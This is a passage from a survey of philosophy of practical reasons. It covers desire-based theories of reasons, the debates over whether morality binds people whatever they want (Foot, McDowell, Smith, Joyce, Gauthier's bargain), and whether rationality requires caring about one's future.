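Several desires can therefore explain the same reason. Susan wants a cup of coffee, and she also wants to discuss an idea with other philosophers, who tend to gather wherever there is coffee. Each desire explains why the coffee in the lounge is a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost either one. Schroeder hopes that some reasons are like this for everybody, because *any* desire a person might have would explain them. David Velleman has suggested that there may be some aim that all agents share, which would also give everyone certain reasons. On Schroeder's proposal, which doesn't require a shared aim, Liz would keep her reason to help Katie whichever desire she lost.

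This is plausible only if actions can serve desires very easily, and Schroeder argues that they can. Suppose you want to get home by six and can take one of three roads. The first will certainly get you there on time, but it runs through an ugly part of town. The second is pretty and gives you an even chance, and the third is equally pretty but certain to make you late. You have some reason to take the second road, since it is better than the third in one respect and no worse in any other. This remains true even if its chance of getting you home on time falls to one in a hundred. If a tiny chance is enough, it is less far-fetched that acting well promotes nearly any desire at least a little.

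But a reason like that seems far too weak, since Katie's need should weigh heavily with everyone. This worry depends on the third assumption, which Schroeder calls *Proportionalism*. On this view, a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire. It fits Ronnie's case, since he has more reason to go the more he loves dancing and the fewer other places there are to dance. But Schroeder denies that it holds for all reasons.

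He holds instead that a reason is weighty if people *ought* to give it weight when they deliberate. What people ought to do depends on their reasons, so the weight of one reason depends on further reasons for giving it more or less weight. He illustrates this with a reason for belief. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle, you have a good reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, you should give less weight to what you saw. If their mother says that the twin is in Bangkok, you should worry less about the twin, but if she is a notorious liar, you should give less weight to what she says. The weight of these reasons has little to do with how strongly you want anything.

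### Too many reasons

The opposite objection is that desire-based theories give people reasons for actions that nothing seems to favour. Schroeder imagines a cousin, Lucille, who wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and an aunt, Margaret, who wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. Lucille seems to have no reason at all to stake out victims, and Margaret seems to have none to build a spacecraft in her back garden. The problem is worse for desire-based theorists who accept Proportionalism, because they must conclude that if Lucille wants to be an axe-murderer more than anything else, she ought, all things considered, to stake out victims.

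Schroeder accepts that Lucille and Margaret have these reasons but thinks they are very weak. He argues that it sounds false to say they have them at all because, when we tell someone there is a reason to do something, we usually mean a reason worth her attention. She is even more likely to assume it's a good reason if we don't say what it is, since there is hardly any point in mentioning a weak reason without naming it. So the claim should sound less odd once we name the reason, and even less odd once we add that it is weak.

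Schroeder's test case is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds obviously false. The reason to eat it is that it contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and if anything is a reason to eat a car, surely that is. Schroeder adds that it's about as bad as a reason can be, and that you would be irrational even to consider acting on it. The claim now sounds a little more reasonable, as he predicted.

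Hubin defends a similar reply with an analogy. A passenger in a boat driven forward by a powerful propeller can't tell whether a feeble one is also pushing the other way. Likewise, when a person has overwhelming reasons against doing something, we shouldn't expect to notice a slight reason in favour of it.

This works well for the car, but less well for Lucille. Suppose we say that her reason for following a certain man is that he walks home alone, and that this reason is very weak. It still sounds wrong to say that his walking home alone counts in favour of following him. We can easily accept that his habits would help her to *succeed*, but so can a value-based theorist.

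### Holding the two replies together

Schroeder's two replies are consistent, but the first makes the second harder to defend. To give Liz a reason to help Katie, he has to set a low bar for what counts as a reason, and then people have reasons to do almost anything. In *Hypotheticalism*, McPherson calls this *explosion*. If any chance of satisfying a desire is enough, then wanting to get home on time gives you a reason to scratch your ear, run the other way or try to drive off a cliff, since each of these would get you home on time in some possible situation.

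Schroeder can answer that an action must make it *more* likely that you get what you want than doing nothing would. This excludes driving off the cliff, at least in normal circumstances, but it also makes Liz's case harder. If all she wants is to catch a train, stopping to help Katie may make her less likely to catch it. So tightening the test to avoid giving everyone a reason to do almost anything may leave some people with no reason to help.

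Alex Gregory makes a related complaint in a review of Schroeder's book. On Schroeder's account, any fact that helps explain why an action would promote a desire is a reason for the action. But many such facts don't seem to be reasons. For example, going to the party would let Ronnie dance partly because the floor there is strong enough to hold the dancers, but it would be strange to list the floor's strength among his reasons for going.

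Even if everybody has some reason to help Katie, everybody may also have some reason to walk past her. Schroeder must therefore rely almost entirely on his account of weight to explain why Katie's need is weighty for Liz, who doesn't care about it, and why Lucille's reasons are trivial, although she cares about murder more than anything. Rejecting Proportionalism allows for these results but doesn't guarantee them, since Lucille's desires would seem to give her excellent reasons to pay close attention to the habits of her victims. In his book, Schroeder tries to exclude such reasons by counting only those that people share simply because they are engaged in weighing reasons. His account then depends on whether people who have nothing else in common share enough of these reasons to make Katie's need weighty for all of them. Schroeder admits that he still has a lot to explain here, and for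 now his theory seems to show only that a desire-based theorist isn't forced to say the wrong thing about Liz and Lucille.

### The agony argument

Not everyone finds it obvious that Liz has a reason to help Katie. Derek Parfit used an example that is harder to dispute in *On What Matters* (2011). His argument, which Sobel examines in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), runs roughly as follows.

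1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons depend on her present desires, or on the desires she would have now after informed deliberation.
3. Someone might have no such desire that avoiding future agony would serve.
4. So a desire-based theory implies that this person has no reason now to avoid it.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

One reply is that the third premise describes something impossible, because a sensation isn't agony unless the person strongly wants it to stop. Parfit agreed that people in agony want it to stop, but his example concerns someone who isn't in agony yet. She may know that she will desperately want relief next month and still not care about that now.

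Parfit also distinguished disliking a sensation from wanting not to have it. He thought that a painful experience is bad because the person dislikes the sensation, and that we have no reasons for such likes and dislikes, though they give us reasons. He argued that they aren't desires, because we can dislike only what we are feeling now but can want to avoid a future pain. Sobel replies that this shows only that dislikes differ from *some* desires. They could be a special kind of desire, directed at what a present experience is like. This would explain why they give such good reasons, since nobody could be better informed about how an experience feels than the person having it.

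Roger Crisp has suggested that someone can want a feeling without liking it. A person who has never felt serious pain might briefly want it to continue because it is new to him, without enjoying it at all. Sobel answers that this person wants the novelty, not the feeling itself. He also thinks it matters little whether a dislike is strictly a desire. If people's reasons come from their happening to like some things and dislike others, for no further reason, then most of what desire-based theorists believe is true.

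The harder problem is to explain how a dislike that someone will have next month gives her a reason today. Sobel proposes the *Reasons Transfer Principle*, according to which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring that about. On this principle, the woman who is indifferent to her future agony has a reason now to prevent it, although preventing it would serve nothing she now wants.

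Sobel argues that a desire-based theorist can impose such a principle on someone who doesn't care about it, because the theorist already holds at least one principle of this kind. Her principle that desires give reasons applies even to people who reject it. The new principle also doesn't imply that any particular thing is worth wanting. If someone will later hate the taste of coffee, it gives them a reason to avoid coffee then, and if they will love it, a reason to make sure there is some.

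Thomas Hurka worried that if future desires count, past ones should too. If a man wanted at five to drive a fire engine when he was fifty, that desire doesn't seem to give him a reason to do it at fifty. Sobel answers that perhaps a desire gives a reason only if the person has it at the time it would be satisfied. At fifty the man no longer wants to drive the fire engine, so no reason transfers. Sobel finds it harder to deal with people whose values will change for the worse. A kind man who knows that he will become cruel would apparently have a reason now to help his later self hurt people.

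Michael Smith argued instead that a person who cares about present agony but ignores future agony makes an arbitrary distinction, so their desires fit together less well than they could. Parfit replied that a preference is arbitrary only if nothing about its object gives us a reason for it, and that a desire-based theorist can't say this. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith maintains that Parfit's criticisms of desire-based theories are mistaken.

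Sobel's reply seems to preserve the claim that all reasons come ultimately from what people favour and disfavour. But it gives up Williams's requirement that a person could reach her reasons by deliberating from what moves her now, unless sound deliberation already includes concern for her later desires. The reply also doesn't help a strict instrumentalist, who needs a second principle to criticise the indifferent woman because she isn't failing to take the means to any end she has. Sobel suspects that Parfit's real target was Williams's view, and says that if Sobel's own theory doesn't count as "subjectivism", its defenders should accept losing the label.

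The blog post *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) accepts the agony argument but points out that it also counts against nihilists about reasons. The post prefers to object to what desire-based theories say in *favour* of actions. Suppose Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy, and doing so would best satisfy his desires. Most desire-based theorists have to say that he ought to do it, which a nihilist would never say. Lucille's case raises the same problem, and rejecting Proportionalism may help with it. That doesn't help with the agony argument, because the person in that argument has no relevant desire at all.

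### Desires that nobody has reason to have

Parfit had another argument, which doesn't depend on agony. A person may want money to buy a ticket, and want the ticket to hear a concert, but eventually we come to something she wants without any desire-based reason to want it. Parfit denied that such a desire could give her a reason for anything, and concluded that desire-based theories are "built on sand".

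Sobel replies that Parfit can't be relying on a general rule that only states we have reason to be in can give reasons, because Parfit himself held that we have no reason to like one taste more than another but that our likings give us reasons. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, had earlier argued that neither Parfit nor T. M. Scanlon had offered a plausible alternative to desires as the source of reasons in matters of mere taste. Tanyi (2011), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, examines whether these likings are a counterexample to the view that desires always rest on reasons.

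In *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, Shemmer (2013) defends desire-based reasons while agreeing with Parfit that a desire can't give a person a reason to act unless she has a reason to keep the desire. He thinks the desire itself can supply this reason. His view applies to desires that a person endorses, which on Michael Bratman's account means having a policy of treating them as reasons. Suppose that wanting to play chess gives someone a reason to play, but no reason to go on wanting to. Then it wouldn't be irrational for her to will the desire away, if she could, and her reason to play would disappear with it. Shemmer thinks this can't be right, because it is irrational, other things being equal, to get rid of a reason just by willing it away.

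That last claim is doubtful. A thirsty woman has a reason to drink, and she may have a settled policy of drinking when thirsty. But if her thirst could vanish harmlessly, she would lose nothing by letting it go. Shemmer's view fits projects and loyalties better than appetites, since people often want to remain people who care about chess or an old friend.

In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Alex Gregory argues that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. If this is right, Ronnie's desire to dance can be mistaken, as any belief can, and it is hard to see how the desire could create the reason it is about. A desire-based theorist will probably answer that Ronnie could love dancing without having any view about his reasons, just as a child can.

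### Markovits and the value of persons

In *Moral Reason* (2014), Julia Markovits starts from internalism but tries to establish the universal moral reasons that Williams rejected. Like the argument Korsgaard found in Kant, hers moves from the value of a person's ends to the value of the person, and then to the value of everyone else. Markovits thinks that a person must herself matter if her ends are to matter because they matter to *her*, and that consistency then requires her to treat other people as mattering too. If so, Liz's own commitments give her a reason to help Katie, whatever her particular ends are.

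Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, describes the book as an exceptionally clear argument that immoral action is always incoherent, and takes up its challenge to say which step fails. A desire-based theorist can resist the argument at the start. On the view Sobel defended against Parfit, Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he likes to dance, and the explanation ends there, without a further claim that Ronnie is important.

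Markovits could answer that nobody can take her own projects seriously while thinking that she doesn't matter at all. That is plausible about most people, but Liz could think that she matters *to herself* and agree that Katie matters to Katie in the same way. Ronnie's love of dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go to the party without giving Bradley one, and Markovits needs to show why a person's importance to herself doesn't likewise give reasons only to her.

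## Does morality bind people whatever they want?

Whether Liz has a reason to help Katie is one instance of a general question about morality. If we advise a traveller to take a certain train because we think he is going home, we withdraw the advice when we learn he is going somewhere else. But we don't stop telling a man to pull a child out of a pond when we learn he has no interest in the child.

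In the *Groundwork* (quoted here from an older English translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*), Kant treated moral demands as categorical. They hold "without reference to another end", so they apply to someone even if they serve none of that person's ends. But he admitted that showing what duties would have to be like did not yet prove that there are any, so someone can accept his account of duty and still doubt that anyone has duties.

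### The club secretary

The best-known challenge to Kant's claim is Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Foot, who came up with the traveller example, agrees that a moral "should" applies even if the person doesn't care. But she points out that the same is true of etiquette. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't say he was mistaken when he learns that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone thinks that such rules give everyone a reason to obey them.

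Kant's defenders therefore need to find something that moral rules have and club rules lack. They might say that people who reject morality are inconsistent. Foot replies that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He never accepted the rules he breaks, and he can consistently want other people not to treat him as he treats them. She also thinks he need not be irrational, because irrational actions are those that defeat a person's own purposes.

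Others say that people simply *have to* do what morality requires. Foot considers what "have to" ordinarily means. Someone has to go along when strong men are dragging him, and someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it. A nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted a role. But moral demands don't apply to people under compulsion, and they aren't supposed to depend on penalties or on roles that people can give up. Foot suspects that people feel they have to act morally only because they were taught morality so strictly. She compares this to the feeling of falling, which a person can have without believing that she is falling.

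The comparison doesn't establish that moral considerations are like rules of etiquette in this respect. Foot's case for that relies on her opponents' failure to explain the difference, and on a view of irrationality close to instrumentalism. A value-based theorist can agree that the man by the pond is not irrational and still think he has a reason to help. The theorist can also agree that "it's against the rules" is never a reason by itself. The reason to pull the child out is that otherwise she will drown, and no comparable reason supports the rule about invitations.

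### An army of volunteers

If Foot is right, we can't give an indifferent man a reason to help just by telling him that he ought to. We can still truly say that he ought to care about other people, and call him wicked. But Foot thinks that anyone who expects the word "ought" to give the man a reason is trying to give the word "a magic force".

Foot thinks most of morality would remain without categorical imperatives. Kant feared otherwise partly because he believed that people who aren't acting from duty always act for their own pleasure or happiness. If so, a person without categorical imperatives would be honest only when it benefited him. Foot rejects this psychology. A man may want his sick neighbour to get well, with no thought for his own reputation, and then he has the end that a charitable person should have. Another may act justly because he loves truth and liberty. It's harder to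 explain why someone would be honest when no good will come of it, but Foot suggests he may want to live openly with his neighbours.

Such people might stop caring. Foot mentions the citizens of Leningrad, who held out through a terrible siege even though their only protection from the German army was a loyalty to the city that they might not have had. She suggests that we think of ourselves as volunteers who have banded together to fight for liberty and justice.

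Foot's view is a good answer to moral people who worry that morality will collapse without Kant, but it offers less to someone who wants to tell a slave owner that he has made a mistake. The volunteers can free his slaves and have their own reasons to do so, but he may have no reason, on this view, to let them go.

### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot later abandoned the comparison with etiquette, according to a 2021 article for teachers by Women in Parenthesis, a research project on Foot and her Oxford contemporaries. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she explained that she had earlier assumed that a rational action must serve the agent's desires or interests, and had then asked whether moral action could pass this test. The philosopher Warren Quinn persuaded her to question the test itself. He asked why being rational should be so important if practical rationality only helps people get what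 they want, however shameful it is.

Foot came to think that having decent ends is part of being practically rational. She based this on a comparison with other living things. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective as a wolf, because wolves live by hunting together. Human beings depend on trusting one another's promises, so a person who gives no weight to his promises is defective too. His defect is in how he chooses, so he reasons badly even if he gets everything he wants.

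An instrumentalist will ask why a man who does well out of breaking his promises should care what human beings generally need. Foot had asked the same question about etiquette. She later held that the instrumentalist has no right to assume that every reason must depend on a desire, since that is itself a contested theory of rationality. This seems fair, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

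### What the virtuous person sees

John McDowell replied to Foot in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). He agreed that a person who sees no reason to act morally need not be irrational, but he denied that the reason to act morally depends on a desire.

Suppose the guests at a dinner start teasing a shy man, and a kind woman changes the subject. Foot would say that the woman has a reason to do so because she wants to spare him. On McDowell's view, her understanding of the man's situation is enough to explain what she did. We can say that she wanted to spare him, but we say this because she saw his shyness as a reason to step in, and the desire adds nothing separate to the explanation. If another guest knows that the man is shy and keeps teasing him, McDowell would say that this guest doesn't fully appreciate what it means for someone to be shy.

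In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) defends McDowell's view and explores his idea that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. Usually, when one reason outweighs another, the weaker one still counts for something. But on this view, if the kind woman thinks of a very funny remark at the shy man's expense, the laugh she would get is no reason at all to make it. This is plausible for cruel jokes, but less so for someone who risks her life to save a stranger, since she surely still has some reason to stay alive.

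A more serious difficulty is the guest who understands the shy man better than anyone else at the table and uses that understanding to choose the most hurtful remarks. McDowell has to say that this guest still misses something. If the guest misses only that the man's misery is a reason to stop, a desire-based theorist will answer that he had no such reason. Bakhurst considers a different objection, that moral reasons as McDowell conceives them are incomplete without Kant's appeal to pure practical reason, and concludes that it fails. McDowell seems to show that people can act morally without first having a separate desire to, but he doesn't give us a way to prove to the cruel guest that he is missing anything.

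### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith thinks we can say what the cruel guest is missing without relying on a virtuous person's way of seeing. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what a person has reason to do is what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. That self knows all the relevant facts, has no false beliefs, and has reflected on her desires until they form a coherent and unified set. If all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, as Smith thinks, and they would want the teasing to stop, then the cruel guest has a reason to stop, whatever he wants now.

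Smith supports convergence mainly by pointing to the way people argue about reasons. When two people disagree about whether there is reason to take in refugees, they seem to disagree about a single question, rather than each reporting what an improved version of themselves would want. But this shows at most that people *assume* their improved selves would converge.

Smith also pointed to the progress of moral argument. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery and now mostly agree, partly because of arguments. But power and war changed some minds too, and the people who changed their minds generally already had some concern for fairness or for others' suffering. It's hard to infer anything from this about someone who never had such concerns.

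It isn't obvious that the demand for coherence would produce convergence by itself. Suppose the cruel guest enjoys humiliating everyone except his sister, whom he pities. His desires would be more unified if he pitied everyone or if he stopped pitying her, and the second change is smaller. To explain why full rationality would lead him to pity everyone instead, Smith seems to need a further claim about which desires are better, and desire-based theorists deny such claims. Smith accepted that if rational people would not converge, the kind of reasons that moral judgments presuppose would not exist.

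### An authority that nothing has

Error theorists think that this is how things are. Richard Joyce's argument in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) is roughly as follows.

1. To say that someone morally must do something implies that he has a reason to do it whatever his ends are.
2. Nobody has reasons of this kind.
3. So no such moral claim is true.

Joyce illustrates the first step with Celadus, a man the Romans forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. These rules apply to Celadus, but he may have no reason to obey them if throwing sand would save his life. Joyce thinks we expect morality to have more authority than this. Most people would not accept that a murderer had no reason to refrain just because he showed that killing served his ends perfectly.

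Foot in 1972 and Joyce would agree about what Celadus and the murderer have reason to do. They disagree about whether morality's special authority is part of what moral words mean. Foot treated the belief in that authority like the belief that whales are fish, which people gave up while continuing to talk about whales. Joyce treats it like the belief in magic; when people gave that up, they concluded that there were no witches. There may be no clear answer about which comparison is closer, and Joyce himself thinks it could be useful to keep using moral language as a kind of fiction.

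The second step matters more for instrumentalism. Joyce defends it with a theory on which a person's reasons depend on what she would want after reflecting with full information. The error theory therefore faces the difficulties of desire-based theories, including Parfit's argument about future agony. Hampton's charge also applies to any error theorist who thinks that everyone ought to be means-end coherent.

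### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier tried to answer the amoral person without any of these claims about authority. He looked for moral requirements in the pursuit of whatever ends people have, even if they care nothing for one another, whereas Korsgaard had looked for them in the nature of willing. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) takes up a question that Thomas Hobbes gave to a character called the Foole. The Foole asks whether it is rational to keep an agreement when breaking it would be to one's advantage, even if making it was rational.

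Suppose two strangers agree to exchange sealed parcels. Each can cooperate by sending the promised goods or defect by sending a box of stones. The table gives your payoff first and the other person's second.

| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the other person cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If she defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So you do better by defecting whatever she does, and the same is true of her. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1 when you could each have had 2.

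Gauthier's solution is to have agents choose a disposition and not just an action. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever maximises her own utility, so she defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers get 2 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet straightforward maximisers. Straightforward maximisers get 1 whomever they meet. An agent therefore does better as a constrained maximiser, as long as there is some chance of meeting another.

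In practice, people can only partly read each other's dispositions. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out Gauthier's general condition for such cases. Let *r* be the share of cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a defector exploits a cooperator he meets. With the payoffs above, the condition follows in five steps.

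1. When two cooperators meet, they get 2 each if they recognise each other. Otherwise both defect and get 1. The meeting is worth 1 + *p* to each of them on average.
2. When a cooperator meets a defector, she gets 0 if he exploits her and 1 if he doesn't. The meeting is worth 1 − *q* to her on average.
3. A cooperator meets other cooperators with probability *r* and defectors with probability 1 − *r*. Her overall average is *r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), which equals 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
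4. A defector gets 3 when he exploits a cooperator and 1 the rest of the time. His overall average is 1 + 2*rq*.
5. So the cooperator does better only if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. This simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population cooperates, cooperators do better than defectors only if *p* is more than three times *q*. Suppose cooperators recognise each other 80 per cent of the time (*p*) and defectors exploit them 20 per cent of the time (*q*). Then a cooperator averages 1.3 and a defector 1.2. But if defectors exploit them 30 per cent of the time, a cooperator averages 1.25 and a defector 1.3. If only one person in ten cooperates, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*.

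Whether a person benefits from being moral therefore depends on who else is moral, how well people judge character, and what that person is like. An exceptionally good liar, for example, exploits cooperators more often than other defectors do, so the argument gives him less reason to become trustworthy.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument arguably works only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as a fixed number, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose. When *p* is four times *q*, cooperating is the better choice only if more than a third of the population already cooperates. People who expect fewer cooperators than that will choose to defect, and so their expectation will come true.

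### Asking what we should do

Some game theorists object that Gauthier's view contradicts itself. They argue that if payoffs represent what a rational player would choose, then a rational player who gets a higher payoff by defecting must defect. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, answers that we can define payoffs by the choices people make when no other rational agent is involved. This definition leaves open whether a rational player may cooperate.

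Sugden thinks Gauthier's idea is close to what he calls *team reasoning*. Two footballers, for example, might each have to move left or right without time to communicate. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both go right, they have an 11 per cent chance, and if they split, they have none. They should both go right. But a player who asks only what *he* should do, given what he expects his teammate to do, can't reach this answer, because going right is better only if his teammate goes right too. The players need to ask what *they* should do.

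This gap in the usual theory of rational choice isn't due to selfishness, since the footballers want the same thing. But it doesn't follow that the Foole must also think as a member of a team, because each of the strangers would gain by sending stones, while neither footballer would gain by going his own way. Someone who cares only about his own payoff still needs a reason to ask what is best for both people.

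### People who can't retaliate

Gauthier's argument offers less protection to people who have nothing to bargain with. Suppose a nurse can steal from a bedridden patient who can't resist or tell anyone, and who has nothing to offer her. The nurse loses no cooperation by stealing, so Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to refrain. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who can't contribute to it, such as animals and some severely disabled people. The patient might still be safe if she has loving relatives whom the nurse wouldn't want to anger. But then her safety depends on what other people happen to care about, as it does on Foot's 1972 view.

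Gauthier did require that no one start bargaining from a position gained by making others worse off. But the nurse has a reason to respect this requirement only if she wants to cooperate with the patient, and she doesn't.

A related problem arises even among equals. Gauthier asks people to follow the principles they would have agreed on in a fair bargain, although no such bargain took place. He later said this brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may be a good reason for someone who values voluntary association, but Gauthier promised an argument that would work whatever people value.

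Even when Gauthier's theory implies that an action is wrong, it seems to give the wrong reason. If the patient could retaliate, the nurse's mistake would be that she had damaged her own prospects. Foot's charitable man would leave the money alone for the patient's sake.

### Coconuts and manuscripts

Suppose that being trustworthy benefits you, and that you have become trustworthy for this reason. You now have a chance to break a promise secretly and profit from it. Gauthier held that keeping the promise is rational, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that an act can be irrational even if it comes from such a disposition.

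Parfit imagines that he and another person are alone on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. The other person tries to make Parfit his slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. Parfit protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. It was rational for Parfit to become someone who ignores threats, so on Gauthier's view it is rational for him to refuse and die.

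Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but he later argued that it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. Parfit replies by changing the story so that ignoring threats saved his life last year and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has still been good for him on balance, so even the revised view implies that he should ignore the threat and die for the sake of a coconut.

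Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is in your interests *now*. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but he would lose the argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits you while other people are deciding whether to deal with you, but when it is your turn to keep the bargain, you may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to cheat.

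In another of Parfit's cases, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but it's very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational too. Gauthier replied that such crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. But if the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

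Gauthier also argued that we would be better off if we believed his theory, since people who think it rational to keep their promises find it easier to be trustworthy. At first he relied on the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it is likely to be best for the agent. On that theory, it is rational to adopt any belief that benefits us, including belief in Gauthier's theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories conflict, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. Gauthier later dropped the self-interest theory as a premise and argued for his own theory directly, but the benefits of believing a theory are like the billionaire's prize for intending to drink a toxin. They may give the Foole a reason to make himself believe that keeping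 his promises is always rational, but they are not evidence that it is.

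## Must a rational agent care about its own future?

Gauthier began with the self-interest theory because it seems obviously rational to look after oneself. Most people think this includes looking after one's future, and they call someone who neglects it imprudent. But an instrumentalist has trouble saying what such a person does wrong if she doesn't now care about her future.

Suppose Nora can have an injection today that will prevent an attack of kidney stones next year. The injection would cause her one unit of pain, and the attack would cause ten. She knows this, and knows that the pain next year will be hers. But she does not now care about anything that will happen to her next year, so she refuses the injection.

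Most people discount the future to some extent, but few discount it enough to refuse the injection. If Nora cared half as much about next year's pain as about today's, the attack would count as five units and the injection would be worth having. In general, if she multiplies next year's pain by a fraction *d*, the injection serves her present concerns when 10*d* is greater than 1. But Nora's *d* is zero, so the injection would hurt her today without preventing any pain she now cares about.

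Nora isn't means-end incoherent, because she intends no end that requires the injection. Howard, by contrast, was afraid of needles but wanted to be healthy. An instrumentalist can reply that people like Nora are rare, but prudence would still be a requirement only for people who already care about their future. Hume accepted this when he said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good.

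### Sidgwick's question and Nagel's answer

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick noticed that people who demand a justification for morality seldom demand one for prudence. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick thought the egoist could similarly be asked why he should give up a pleasure today for a bigger one later. He admitted that this question sounds paradoxical to common sense. But followers of Hume, who think the self is only a series of connected experiences, can't dismiss it as absurd. They have to explain why one part of a series should care more about another part of the same series than about a different series.

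Thomas Nagel tried to answer Sidgwick's question in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If you will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian, you seem to have a reason to start learning it now, whether or not you want to. His argument, applied to Nora, is roughly as follows.

1. Nora must be able to think of the present as one time among others that are equally real.
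2. So she must be able to make the same judgment about a time, in the same sense, whether that time is present or future.
3. Next year, she will judge that there is a reason to prevent her pain, and this judgment will tend to move her to act.
4. So she must be able to make that judgment now, and it must tend to move her now.
5. If it doesn't, she is failing to see the present as just one time among others.

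Nora can resist the second step. She can agree that next year's attack will be real and still say that it doesn't matter to her now. The pain she suffered last year was real too, and she may not mind it now. Nagel's argument concerns reasons to bring things about, so it doesn't require her to do anything about past pain. But the example suggests that people can believe a pain is real without caring about it.

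Nagel gave a parallel argument about other people. He thought that someone unmoved by a stranger's needs fails to see himself as one person among others who are equally real. So if Nagel is right about Nora, he may also be right about the egoist, who can't easily use the first argument while rejecting the second.

### Is egoism just efficient pursuit of one's ends?

Some philosophers and economists think prudence needs no separate argument. They identify a person's good with getting as much as possible of what she wants, and they think that in pursuing this maximum she is simply taking the means to her ends. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that this combination of egoism and instrumentalism is incoherent. The instrumental principle doesn't specify any ends, but egoism requires everyone to pursue the maximum satisfaction of her desires as an end, and to prefer it to any single thing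 she wants.

An egoist may reply that the maximum isn't a further end, because it consists of the ends the person already has. Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that because each person desires his own happiness, the sum of everyone's happiness is desirable. But producing the greatest total may require sacrificing one person's happiness, and he can ask why he should accept this. Similarly, satisfying a person's desires as fully as possible may mean frustrating even a very strong desire. Having all these desires doesn't explain why she should give priority to the total.

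Another reply is that people only "really" want what fits with their happiness. Korsgaard finds this psychological claim hilarious, and cites Bishop Butler's remark that people sacrifice their greatest known interest to passing inclinations every day. She also warns that the word "interest" can hide the problem. If a person's interests are whatever attracts her, they may conflict with her happiness. If they are whatever reason favours her pursuing, then it is trivially true that reason favours pursuing them.

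Kant had trouble with prudence too. He described a man with gout who considers enjoying something that is bad for him, since he can't be sure that health would make him happy. Kant classed the demands of prudence as hypothetical imperatives because he thought everyone has happiness as an end by natural necessity. Korsgaard objects that if people can't help pursuing happiness, they don't need an imperative to pursue it. If they merely can't help *wanting* it, happiness is one desire among many, and it doesn't follow that they should give it priority.

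Instrumentalists can still tell the thesis writer to put her health before her deadline, if she ranks them that way herself. But Nora doesn't rank next year's comfort above today's. To criticise her, an egoist has to say that she should count desires she doesn't have yet, and this is a claim about which ends to have. Korsgaard concludes only that egoism's defenders need an argument about what is good, not that egoism is false.

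### Three theories and three versions

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares three rival kinds of theory. Moral theories may require people to make sacrifices for others. According to the *self-interest theory*, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for him over his whole life, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him. On the *present-aim theory*, what a person has most reason to do depends on his aims at the time of acting.

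Parfit thought that philosophers often overlook the present-aim theory, or assume that it always agrees with the self-interest theory. In his example, he chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows that if he let them die he would feel no remorse and would have a good life, but he most wants to save them. A self-interest theorist must call this choice irrational, while a present-aim theorist can call it rational, and can say the same of an artist who ruins her health to finish a masterpiece.

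The present-aim theory has three versions, which differ over Nora.

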